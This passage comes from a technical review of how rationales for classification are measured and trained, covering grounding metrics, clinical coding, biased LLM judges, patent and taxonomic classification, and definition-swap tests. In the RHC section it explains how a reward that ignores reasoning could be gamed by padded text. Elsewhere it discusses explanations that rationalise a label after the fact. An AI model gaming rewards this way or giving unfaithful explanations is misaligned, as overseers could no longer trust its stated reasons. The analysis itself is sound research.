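REV scores the bare answer higher than the facts, while RORA scores the facts about the same with or without the answer attached. RORA's scores for individual rationales also correlated much better with human ratings than REV's did (0.36 compared with 0.05), though 0.36 is still modest.

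RORA doesn't measure truth either, and its human raters were told to ignore factual errors. According to one model-written rationale, the Great Wall of China is 1,948 km long and could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago. That length is wrong, and it is also too short to span the distance between the two cities.

### Why these measures don't transfer directly to classification

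Neither paper tests a taxonomy with written definitions, where two problems would arise. A good explanation for a common-sense question adds knowledge that the question leaves out, but in classification the relevant facts should already be in the document. A rationale that picks out the deciding sentence of a long patent can still earn credit, because it makes the label easier for a limited evaluator to predict. But an invented feature that fits the class perfectly would also earn credit, perhaps more. Rewarding new information could therefore encourage rationales that aren't grounded in the document.

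RORA's leak detector might discount valid evidence along with the recited definition. In a yes/no question, a word that lets a simple model guess the answer is probably a giveaway. But in patent classification, "packets" and "check bits" let a simple model guess H04L because they are evidence for that class, and the rationale should contain them. Adding the definition to the baseline would help to separate such evidence from the recited definition, since words that appear only in the rationale would then count as new, but nobody seems to have tried this.

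Later measures differ in how they handle empty reasoning. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) calculates how much each step of a model's reasoning reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. It does not correct for leaks, so a step that just states the answer would probably score well. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses separate scores for how far a rationale merely explains the question or the predicted answer and for how much information it adds. It also records whether any step states a conclusion outright, because such a step in the middle of the reasoning strongly influences what follows.

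*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies reasoning that a model writes when it already knows the answer. The model writes an outline, then the full reasoning. The paper shows mathematically that removing all trace of the answer from the outline doesn't guarantee less dependence on the answer overall, because the full reasoning may depend on it more when the outline gives too little guidance.

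Other researchers ask a language model to judge the rationale directly. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, a large Qwen model rates from 1 to 5 whether a rationale provides new knowledge beyond the claim. *CoRA* (2026) rewards a model during training for using relevant evidence and connecting it to the chosen answer, as well as for accuracy and confidence. Its rubric scores support for the answer separately from correctness, so a well-argued wrong answer can still score well for support.

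An explanation that only restates the label has less of an advantage when an observer must use it to predict the model's output on other inputs, because restating one label helps little in guessing the next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' explanations eliminated between 11.0% and 36.5% of an observer's errors on this test. This is evidence about process faithfulness, not grounding.

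### Comparing the note, the evidence and the code

The clearest examples of checking a rationale against both the input and the definition come from medical coding. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a model misread an ordinary haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and assigned a diabetes code. A rationale that cited a high A1c would have matched the code's definition well, so the mistake could be found only by checking which test was in the patient's record.

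Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, describe a system that brings the record, the evidence and the code descriptions together:

1. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reads a clinical note and lists the documented conditions, each with the passages that support it. It must not output codes at this stage, or infer a diagnosis from lab results, scans or medication alone.
2. A search program matches each condition to the 72,750 final diagnosis codes of ICD-10-CM, working down the hierarchy. A code's score is the average of its own similarity to the condition and its parent's score, so a poor match higher up counts against a code without ruling it out. This gives about 467 candidates per note, which a reranker cuts to 49.
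3. The program adds coding rules in plain text. For example, the code for anaemia in chronic kidney disease, D63.1, comes with a reminder to put the code for the kidney disease first.
4. GPT-4o receives the whole note, the passages, the candidates with their descriptions, and the rules. It gives a verdict on the codes and must copy one or two short quotes from the note for every code it selects.

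The verdict is SUPPORTED if the note explicitly documents the condition, POSSIBLE if the condition is clinically plausible but less explicitly documented, and NOT SUPPORTED otherwise. The final output includes the SUPPORTED and POSSIBLE codes. After considering the conditions separately, the model also checks combination codes, which apply only when several conditions are present.

On 61 hospital notes from the MDACE dataset, with all ICD-10-CM codes available, KREL had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.53. Its F1 score was 0.51, while the best comparison method scored 0.32. The gap was smaller on 500 notes from MIMIC-IV, a larger hospital database, where the F1 scores were 0.39 and 0.33.

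Removing parts of the system shows where the improvement on MDACE comes from:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Simple term extraction instead of step 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| No reranker | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| No coding rules | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| No verification | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Without verification, the system outputs all 49 remaining candidates, so low precision is inevitable. The verifier is still a useful filter. Each note has about nine correct codes, so the verifier removes roughly 38 wrong codes per note and loses slightly less than one correct code. A stricter test would compare it with keeping the reranker's ten best codes.

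Only 30 of the 541 correct codes depend on the rules. KREL found 20 of those 30, while the comparison methods found 6 and 3. Because these codes are so few, a large improvement on them can barely change an average over all codes, even though they are the hardest to justify.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues also examined the quotes. All 286 correct predictions came with at least one, and in 90.6% of cases a quote contained the phrase that human annotators had marked for the code. KREL's other 304 predictions on these notes, more than half of the total, were wrong according to the annotations. The researchers did not examine the quotes for these predictions because the annotators had marked no evidence for them, but these are the cases where checking the quotes would be most useful. A program could at least confirm that each quote appears in the note, and a coder could then judge whether it supports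 the code.

The descriptions and rules also leave out part of the definition. They cover official code descriptions, inclusion terms, instructions about additional codes, and combinations, but not the Excludes notes. A quote about teeth grinding could therefore seem to support F45.8 even if the patient grinds her teeth only in her sleep, which the code excludes.

KREL's evidence also isn't a full rationale, since a quote doesn't show which condition of the definition it meets. *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026), which predicts the codes for a patient's future admission, separates the questions further. Its judge decides separately whether the patient's record supports a candidate, whether medical literature supports the link, and whether the exact code fits. A checker for rationales could likewise give separate verdicts on whether a rationale is grounded in the input and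 whether it matches the definition.

### Evidence that convinces experts and evidence that affects the model

A quote can be genuine and relevant without having influenced the label. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) measured influence and relevance for rationales made up of words from the patient's record.

Li and colleagues tested faithfulness on three older neural classifiers, CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. Each uses *attention*, a set of weights that determines how much each word contributes to the prediction for a given code. The words with the highest weights serve as the rationale. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness by how far the classifier's precision fell.

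With only its 200 most heavily weighted tokens (words or parts of words), which made up 11% to 16% of the text, PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. But deleting the top tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt LAAT, and on the older datasets less than it hurt CAML. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's medical pre-training helps it find relevant information in the remaining text. PLM-ICD does well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, which is a practical example of Shanklin and colleagues' proof that the two measures can disagree.

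*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that highly informative rationales often don't help a model classify the text correctly, and that sufficiency partly reflects how the rest of the text interferes with the rationale. A sufficiency score therefore depends on the discarded words as well as the chosen ones, which is another reason to interpret it with care.

To measure plausibility, Li and colleagues had medical professionals mark the evidence for each code in 150 discharge summaries. The scores below are F1 percentages for overlap with the marked evidence. Matches are counted either by exact passage or by individual token, regardless of position in the text.

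| Source of the rationale | Exact passages | Individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.6 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 18.6 | 35.0 |
| Names of conditions linked to codes | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| PLM-ICD's attention | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| LAAT's attention | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| CAML's attention | 0.1 | 6.5 |

The language models' rationales agree with the experts much more closely, but this doesn't show that they are more faithful. Li and colleagues gave the models the codes and asked for supporting passages, so the models weren't explaining their own predictions, and nobody tested whether the passages affected a prediction. The study reports faithfulness scores only for what it calls "model-generated" rationales, which are the attention-based ones and agree least with the experts.

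The token score may also understate how good the attention rationales are. The experts marked about 13 tokens per code on average, while the attention rationales in the table contain 200 tokens. If those 200 are for a single code, even a rationale that included every token the experts marked would have a token score of only about 12, because the experts hadn't marked most of its tokens.

Training can bring the two kinds of rationale closer together, though sometimes with lower coding accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained PLM-ICD to give more attention to the passages Gemini had chosen, agreement with the experts rose by about one percentage point and coding accuracy hardly changed. A different model, trained to mark evidence and assign codes at the same time, raised the score for exact passages from 4.1 to 26.5, but its macro-F1 for coding was 53.5%, compared with 61.1% for PLM-ICD. A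 hospital might reasonably use one model to assign codes and another to find evidence, as long as nobody presents the evidence as the first model's reasons.

The annotators also couldn't find evidence in the notes for some of the official codes. A checker that requires such evidence will therefore sometimes reject the dataset's label, and these rejections may be correct.

### Judges can rationalise too

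A judge model that sees the document, the rationale and the definition is still a language model, and its verdict may have little to do with its stated reasons. Such judges have a mixed record. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied considerably with the task, the scoring instructions and the model. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* found that direct judges often accept fluent medical reasoning too readily. The most common fault in medical reasoning was a plausible claim with no support, and a rationale that only recites the definition looks the same.

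Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether irrelevant information changes a judge's verdicts and explanations. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was really better. The researchers kept the texts the same and changed only the labels, which named a language model or an older summarisation program as the source. There were five conditions:

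- *Blind:* no labels.
- *Truth:* the correct labels.
- *Flip:* the labels swapped.
- *Placebo:* credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- *Reveal-After:* swapped labels first, then the correct ones.

They also lengthened one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing its content.

They compared three ways of judging. The *direct* judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. The *criteria* judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third method, *Proof-Before-Preference*, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotes from the texts. It can't change the notes afterwards, and it must use only them to score the summaries and reach a verdict.

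| Result across the five models | Direct | Criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised equal summaries as equal, without labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after the correct labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Explanations that echoed the extra length | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Verdicts that shifted towards the longer summary | 4–11% | 9–14% | 0–2% |

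Collecting evidence first helped throughout. Listing criteria helped judges recognise when two summaries were equally good, but it also made them more easily swayed by padding and a confident tone, perhaps because a criterion such as completeness lets the judge justify preferring the longer text. A detailed scoring guide for rationales could have the same effect.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret. With the correct labels, all the changes in the direct judges' verdicts were towards the summary that the labels favoured, but this measures the direction of the changes, not their number. With the labels swapped, almost none of the changes followed the labels. If the two summaries are equally good, swapping the labels should reverse the direction of the changes, so something besides the labels probably affected the verdicts. The experiment also had no condition in which the judge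 reconsidered without new labels, so some verdicts may have changed simply because the judge was asked twice.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. Under their formula, (1 − cosine) / 2, the old and new explanations would have a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would be very rare for two explanations of the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines.

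These judges are small and old by current standards, the only task is summarisation, and there are no confidence intervals, so the experiment can't show how often a current model would misjudge a patent rationale. It does give good reason to worry that the predicted label could influence a judge as the source labels did here. A judge shown the predicted label H04L can easily find something digital in the patent and accept the rationale.

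In KREL's first step, GPT-4o collects passages before it sees any codes, which guards against choosing evidence to fit a code. But the verifier's answer gives the code first, then the verdict, then the quotes. A language model writes in order, so it may choose quotes to suit a verdict it has already given. Putting the quotes first would be a small change.

A checker for rationales could also hide the prediction from its judges. One judge would receive the rationale and the definitions of several sibling classes, and record which conditions of each definition the rationale meets. Another would compare the rationale with the document. If the antenna rationale matched H01Q better than H04L, it would be hard to attribute that to the predicted label, because the first judge never saw it.

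## Giving a reason at each level of the hierarchy

A rationale can give one reason for a patent's section, another for its class and another for its subclass. This structure matches the definitions, which build on the levels above them, and it would let a checker see which level's reason is inadequate.

Jiang and colleagues use a method called Reasoning for Hierarchical Classification (RHC) to train models to write such rationales. One of their examples is a patent on a clock signal generator that delays a reference signal by adjustable amounts. The model chooses section H because the invention concerns electronic circuits, class H03 because it focuses on "fundamental electronic circuitry", and subclass H03L because its core is a delay-locked loop, a circuit that controls the signal's phase.

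The reason for the subclass links a particular part of the invention to the definition of H03L, which covers the automatic control of generators of electronic oscillations or pulses. The reason for the class mostly repeats the class title. None of the reasons explains why a sibling of H03L would be wrong.

### How the model learns to give reasons

RHC starts from a general language model, such as Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, and trains it in three stages:

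1. *Labels only.* The model reads a patent's claims and learns to output the subclass. The training set has 22,500 US patents, spread evenly over 500 subclasses.
2. *Imitation.* The model learns to copy 6,000 step-by-step explanations by GPT-5 that passed the researchers' manual checks.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model writes eight responses for each of the original training patents, and a program scores them. Training then makes the responses that beat the average of their group more likely.

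GPT-5 receives the correct subclass before it writes its explanations, and the prompt tells it to "RECONSTRUCT" the path to that code and treat the code as final. Its explanations therefore argue for a known answer rather than record how a model found it. The prompt includes no definitions, so GPT-5 has to recall what each class covers. The prompt also asks for reasons grounded in the abstract, although GPT-5 receives the claims.

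The prompt also forbids GPT-5 to propose alternative codes. A model trained without comparisons between sibling classes will probably not learn to use exclusions in its explanations, as the school desk example requires. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding evidence against closely related classes as well as evidence for the correct one.

### A reward for each correct level

In the last stage, a response earns credit for each level it gets right:

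R = Σ wᵢ · 1{level i is correct}, with wᵢ = log Kᵢ / Σ log Kⱼ

Kᵢ is the number of classes at level i. For the 8 sections, 117 classes and 500 subclasses in the data, the weights are:

| Level | Number of classes | Natural logarithm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 8 | 2.08 | 0.16 |
| Class | 117 | 4.76 | 0.36 |
| Subclass | 500 | 6.21 | 0.48 |

A response with the right section and class but the wrong subclass therefore scores 0.52. The logarithm keeps the lower levels from dominating the reward. If the weights were proportional to the number of classes, the subclass would count for 80% of the reward and the section for about 1%.

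Jiang and colleagues add a small term based on response length, which they call the format reward. It subtracts nothing from responses of 128 to 384 tokens and up to 0.1 from shorter or longer ones, with the full penalty for a response that is empty or reaches the 512-token limit.

The reward program compares the model's codes with the official ones and counts tokens. It doesn't use the class definitions or assess the reasons. A model could pad "The device has a folded antenna" to 128 tokens, add the codes H, H04 and H04L, and get the full reward for any patent in H04L. Training may still improve the reasons indirectly, since a reason that helps the model find the right code becomes more likely along with that code. But any other text that happens to come before a right code also becomes more likely.

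Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that checks only the subclass. It did about as well, with 59.7% of subclasses correct against 59.9% for the reward by levels, a difference of five patents in a test set of 2,500. With Llama, the simpler reward did slightly better. The similar results are unsurprising, because a model that gets H03L right has normally got H and H03 right too.

Rewards for intermediate steps helped somewhat more in an experiment with photographs. In *TaxonRL*, von Klinski and Schall (2026) trained a model to decide whether two pictures show the same species of bird. Rewarding it for also naming the right order, family and genus raised accuracy from 89.8% to 91.7%. For birds that look alike but are only distantly related, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 79.4%. Unlike patent codes, the names of bird species usually don't contain the names of the levels above them,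 so the model may have had more to learn from the intermediate rewards.

### Results on US and European patents

The European test set contains 2,845 patents from 2024, while the US patents date from 2011 to 2017. All the trained models in the table learned only from US patents.

| Model | US accuracy | US macro-F1 | European accuracy | European macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-for-Patent, labels only | 56.7 | 56.1 | 49.6 | 43.9 |
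| Qwen-2.5-7B, labels only | 56.5 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with RHC | 59.9 | 59.1 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, labels only | 56.7 | 55.9 | 47.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with RHC | 59.0 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5, no training on the task | 55.1 | 47.9 | 56.1 | 47.3 |

RHC raised Qwen's accuracy on US subclasses by 3.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain depends on model size. It was 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters, and at 0.5 billion RHC was 0.4 points less accurate than training on labels alone. On the Web of Science dataset, which has 134 narrow fields under 7 broad ones, RHC raised Qwen's micro-F1 from 85.15% to 87.13%.

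Qwen with RHC is almost ten points less accurate on the European test set than on the US one, while GPT-5 is one point more accurate and leads by six. The trained model has evidently learned some patterns specific to the US office, or to its older patents, along with the classification. It is also only half a point ahead of BERT-for-Patent, an older model that had additional training on patent texts and gives no reasons. GPT-5 is no longer recent, so a current model might well beat both it and Qwen with RHC on either test set.

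### From single reasons to a whole path

Jiang and colleagues checked the reasons by hand in a sample of correctly classified patents. They counted a reason as good if it was correct and cited evidence from the patent. Good reasons made up 94% of those at the section level and 95% at both the class and subclass levels.

A rationale for a subclass needs all three, and the separate figures don't show how often all three are good together. They do set limits:

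1 − (0.06 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≤ P(all three are good) ≤ 0.94

So between 84% and 94% of the paths are fully correct. The figure would be 94% if the faults all fell on the same patents, and 84% if no patent had more than one. If faults at different levels were independent, it would be 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85%.

These percentages exclude the patents that the model misclassified, which make up 40% of the US test set. When those are included, the model gives the right subclass with a fully correct path of reasons for between 50% and 56% of US patents.

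The check covers grounding fairly directly, but definition alignment only in part. Jiang and colleagues don't describe comparing the reasons with the official definitions and their exclusions. They also call most of the faults minor, giving the example of a reason that described A01K as part of a "toys domain", when it belongs to animal husbandry. In a test of definition alignment this would be a serious fault, because the reason gets the class's subject wrong, even if the code is right.

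### What happens when part of the method is removed

The researchers repeated the training with parts left out. The figures are accuracy on US subclasses:

| Version | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.9 | 59.0 |
| Without the first stage (labels only) | 50.5 | 53.5 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| Without the format reward | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Without human filtering | not reported | 58.7 |
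| *For comparison: labels only* | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Learning to write reasons makes the models much worse at classifying at first. Qwen gets 56.5% of subclasses right after training on labels, but only 46.4% after learning to imitate GPT-5's explanations, even though those explanations were good and had been filtered by hand. Reinforcement learning then adds 13.5 points.

In the row for the format reward, where the penalty for short responses was removed, the models stopped giving reasons and wrote only the codes, such as "H H03 H03L". Qwen's accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and Llama's rose by 0.4. The written reasons therefore seem to add almost nothing to accuracy, and the gain over ordinary fine-tuning probably comes from reinforcement learning. However, these models had still learned from GPT-5's explanations in the second stage, so the experiment can't rule out that those explanations helped.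 Training a model by reinforcement without ever showing it a reason would test whether they did.

He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, cite research in which models trained with reinforcement learning classified better without written reasoning than with it, especially smaller models. They train their own image classifier to output the answer directly.

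This also matters for process faithfulness. If a model can predict the same codes without writing reasons, then the reasons may not cause the predictions in a model that does write them. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two models had different training and may work differently. A direct test would change the reason given for the class and check whether the model then chose a different subclass.

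When Jiang and colleagues skipped the human filtering and trained Llama on the same number of unchecked explanations, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but the model's own explanations contained more factual inconsistencies and more reasons with poor support in the patent. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this benefit of filtering. Because the reward ignores the quality of the reasons, that quality depends mainly on the hand-checked examples, and nothing in the last stage protects what the model learned from them.

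### Measuring hierarchical consistency

The patent code H03L begins with the code of its parent class, H03, so a model that writes H03L is unlikely to name the wrong parent. Most class names don't indicate their parent. For example, the name "blue jay" doesn't show that the bird belongs to the order Passeriformes, so a model can name the species correctly but get the order wrong.

A model's predictions have *hierarchical consistency* if its labels at different levels lie on one path through the taxonomy. An easy way to guarantee this is to predict only the leaf and have a program fill in the ancestors by tracing the leaf's parents, as one of the systems in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (2025) does. A wrong leaf can still lead to wrong ancestors. A system that predicts each label independently has no guarantee of consistency, even if its training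 used the hierarchy. *Path-Level Structural and Semantic Alignment for Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Classification* (2026) describes training a classifier on descriptions of whole paths, and acknowledges that the classifier's predicted labels can still be inconsistent.

The most detailed studies of this problem use photographs of plants and animals rather than texts. The usual measure is *hierarchical consistent accuracy* (HCA), the share of items for which the label at every level is correct:

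HCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1{label of item i at level j is correct}

HCA measures accuracy as well as consistency. A model scores zero for a photograph it places on a consistent but wrong path. Since the leaf has to be right too, HCA can never exceed leaf accuracy. Dividing HCA by leaf accuracy gives a better idea of consistency, because it shows how often the whole path is right when the leaf is.

Some other measures give partial credit. If a model gets only the third of six levels wrong, its HCA is 0. The *point-overlap ratio* is the share of correct levels, here 5/6. The strict version counts only the longest unbroken run of correct levels, which gives 3/6. The *top overlap ratio* is the share of neighbouring pairs with both labels correct, here 3/5.

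### Why models get the leaf right and the ancestors wrong

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested image models on about a million multiple-choice questions from six taxonomies. Each question shows a photograph and asks for its class at one level, such as the order or the family. The wrong options are the three classes from that level that best match the picture according to a separate program. They also asked the questions without pictures, giving the name of the species in words instead. The results for plants, with six levels, were:

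| Model | Species right, from a photograph | Whole path right, from a photograph | Whole path right, from the species name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 17.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0% | 32.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 35.5% | 96.7% |

When GPT-4o identified the species correctly, it got the whole path right only 56% of the time. The difficulty of the wrong options doesn't explain this, because even with random wrong options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 93.8% of the plants but had an HCA of only 70.1%.

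Each level is a separate question, so the question about the family doesn't include the model's answer about the species. The model often seems to judge the family directly from the picture, although it could identify the plant first and then recall its family. GPT-4o clearly has the taxonomic knowledge to do this, since it gets 96.7% of the paths right when given the plant's name.

For the open models, Tan and colleagues blame the language model inside the system. They trained a simple classifier for each level, called a *linear probe*, on the model's internal activations. On photographs of birds and plants, the probes were more accurate and more consistent than the model's own answers. The probes did about equally well on activations from the part that processes the image and from the last layer of the language model, so the relevant information isn't lost between the two.

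The probes also worked on text. Using only the activations for a plant's name, they recovered its path almost perfectly in the deeper layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model. The language model itself gets only 64.2% of these paths right. Tan and colleagues say both that open language models lack taxonomic knowledge and that they encode it but can't decode it. The probe results support the second claim, although the probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples of 2,508 species before they were tested on 1,763 others. Like the activations in *NeuroFaith*, the results show that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

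In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) similarly found that language models and their image-trained versions had much the same taxonomic knowledge but differed in how well they applied it. They compared seven language models with versions that had further training on images. In most pairs, both versions did about equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal. But when a question about a written scene replaced "dog" with a broader term such as "animal", the image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs.

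Some of the errors come from the taxonomies. All the models did badly on a set of everyday objects, and even GPT-4o, given the object's name, got only 42.3% of the paths right. In *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, Li, Zheng and Ling (2026) left these questions out of their own tests because many are ambiguous. For a desktop computer, the options include "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment". Only "machine" counts as correct, and without definitions for these classes, nobody could explain why the others are wrong.

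Changing the prompt did little to help. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step raised its HCA on plants from 17.2% to 18.1%. Putting the complete bird taxonomy in the prompt lowered its HCA on photographs from 43.7% to 32.5%, but raised it on the text version from 66.3% to 74.8%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the long taxonomy draws attention away from the picture. Fine-tuning on plant questions helped more, raising HCA from 17.7% to 29.3%.

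These results come from older models, and Tan and colleagues caution against applying their diagnosis to closed models such as GPT-4o, whose internal activations they couldn't examine. They also acknowledge that they may attribute too much of the problem to the language model. But the basic error can occur in any system that assigns labels level by level, including a text classifier.

### Naming the leaf first: VL-Taxon

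Li, Zheng and Ling found a more effective remedy. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list the whole path before answering a question about any level. After training only on plants, the model reached an HCA of 57.5% on plants, compared with 37.3% when trained on answers alone. On animals its HCA dropped to 4.3%, because it had learned to start every list with Plantae, the plant kingdom. It could also list different paths for the same photograph when asked different questions.

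They then gave the model the correct species and asked for the rest of the path. Among the photographs whose species it could already name, the share with a fully correct path rose from 79.1% to 99.5%.

The VL-Taxon method works in two steps. The model first reasons down from the kingdom and names the species without being given any options. It then receives the original question and this species name, reasons down the hierarchy again, and picks an answer.

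The training is similar to RHC's. The model learns from worked examples for half of the plant species, and by reinforcement learning for the other half. The reward checks the form of the response and whether the final answer is correct. The HCA scores were:

| Model | Plants | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.7 | 19.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.8 | 35.7 | 66.4 |
| VL-Taxon (7B) | 63.0 | 43.7 | 60.7 |
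| VL-Taxon without the first step | 49.6 | 34.6 | 54.6 |
| VL-Taxon without written reasoning | 58.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 |

VL-Taxon beats a model ten times its size on plants and animals, though not on birds. Part of the gain comes from identifying more species correctly, but consistency also improves. Among plants whose species the model got right, the share with a fully correct path rose from 43.6% to 84.8%. For animals, it rose from 47.6% to 72.0%, even though the additional training included no animals.

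Naming the species first accounts for more of the improvement than the written reasoning does. Removing that step lowers the score by 6 to 13 points, while removing the reasoning lowers it by 3 to 5. The 3-to-5-point drop may overstate the value of reasoning, because the researchers removed it only when testing a model they had trained to reason. He, Tan and Peng improved consistency without written reasoning by training an image model's internal representations to resemble those of a model specialised in biology, but their gains were much smaller. For a 3-billion-parameter model, HCA on plants rose from 17.9% with reinforcement learning alone to 19.5%.

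A model can also name a consistent path through the hierarchy without justifying it. VL-Taxon's reasoning is largely a list of names and doesn't have to show that the plant in the picture has the features that define its family. In von Klinski and Schall's experiment, the model describes features at each level, but its stated steps and its answer can still diverge. For pairs of photographs of the same species, it gave the right answer 88.2% of the time but the right genus only 74.2% of the time, so at least 14% of these pairs got a right answer after a wrong step. Von Klinski and Schall treat the correlation between correct steps and correct answers as proof that the steps cause the answers, but easy photographs would produce the same correlation by making both more likely to be correct.

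Deriving the ancestors from the leaf also creates a problem for rationales. If a model chooses H04L and then explains that the patent belongs in H04 because H04L is part of H04, the reason for H04 provides no independent check on H04L. The labels would be consistent even if the patent had nothing to do with communication. Giving a reason at each level is a more useful check if each reason cites something in the patent and the model gives the reasons for the upper levels before it commits to a leaf.

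## Testing whether predictions follow the definitions

A model may choose a label because its name seems to fit the text, or because similar texts usually have that label, and then write an explanation that fits the definition. An alignment check can't detect this, because the model would normally choose the same label whether it relied on the definition, the everyday meaning of the name or the labels of similar texts.

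A model may follow the wording of a text instead of the class definitions, and this sometimes shows when the two point to different labels. Halterman and Keith describe a news story in which about three dozen people gathered outside a statehouse to support Donald Trump's impeachment. Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook, the event was a DEMONSTRATION. Mistral-7B labelled it a RALLY and explained that the crowd's behaviour "fits the definition of a rally". The story's first sentence contains the word "rally", and Halterman and Keith suspect that the model picks labels whose names appear in the text.

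A more systematic way to measure definition adherence is to change the definitions and check whether the predictions change to match.

### The swap test

Suppose a codebook has labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ with definitions d₁ to dₙ. A swap test rearranges the names so that no definition keeps its own:

dⱼ gets the name ℓₖ, where k = π(j) and π(j) ≠ j for every j

Here π is the rearrangement of the names, which mathematicians call a derangement. The definitions stay the same. For example, He and colleagues gave the name MOBILIZE to the definition of a protest. A model that follows this codebook should label the report of Sidhoum's hunger strike MOBILIZE.

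Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, sort the answers into four outcomes. For a document that human coders placed in class j, these are:

| Outcome | The model's answer | Example for the hunger strike |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | ℓₖ, the new name of the matching definition | MOBILIZE |
| Original | ℓⱼ, the old name | PROTEST |
| Other | Another label from the codebook | THREATEN |
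| Invalid | No label from the codebook | HUNGER STRIKE |

An answer counted as "Other" may be a mistake the model would have made anyway, or the swap may have caused the mistake. Running the same documents with the original codebook helps to tell these cases apart.

### How often models follow swapped definitions

Mishra and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on three codebooks, which cover protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan, and statements in party manifestos. They used 1,000 documents and ten different swaps for each. The figures are percentages of answers, and the last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen label would match the definition.

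| Codebook | Labels | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 | 12.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 | 8.3 |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 | 2.0 |

The model kept the original label far more often than it followed the definition on two of the codebooks, and somewhat more often on the third. It followed the definitions about as often as random guessing would.

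The swapped definitions still affected Mistral-7B's answers, making them match the original labels less often, even though it didn't follow the new definitions. With the original Pakistan codebook, the model had a weighted F1 (an average over the classes that gives common ones more weight) of 0.545. If the definitions had no influence, about half of its answers should still have matched the original labels after the swap, but only 21% did.

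A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did only slightly better. On a smaller sample of 200 documents per codebook, with one swap, it followed the definition in 24.5% of cases for US protests, 24.5% for Pakistan and none for the manifestos. Among the answers that matched either the definition or the original label, 30%, 35% and 0% matched the definition. For Mistral-7B on the same documents, the figures were 23%, 28% and 10%.

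He and colleagues found similarly low scores for their four small models on 312 political news reports. Weighted F1 against the swapped definitions ranged from 0.064 to 0.191, depending on the type of prompt. In one example, the text said that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The swapped codebook used the name AID for the definition of a threat, but the model still answered THREATEN.

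However, their swapped prompts changed only the name at the head of each entry and kept the original label names elsewhere. PROTEST was still the label for a protest that makes a request in the opening instruction, and for demonstrations in the definition of REQUEST. The prompts therefore contained contradictory instructions. He and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of these contradictions.

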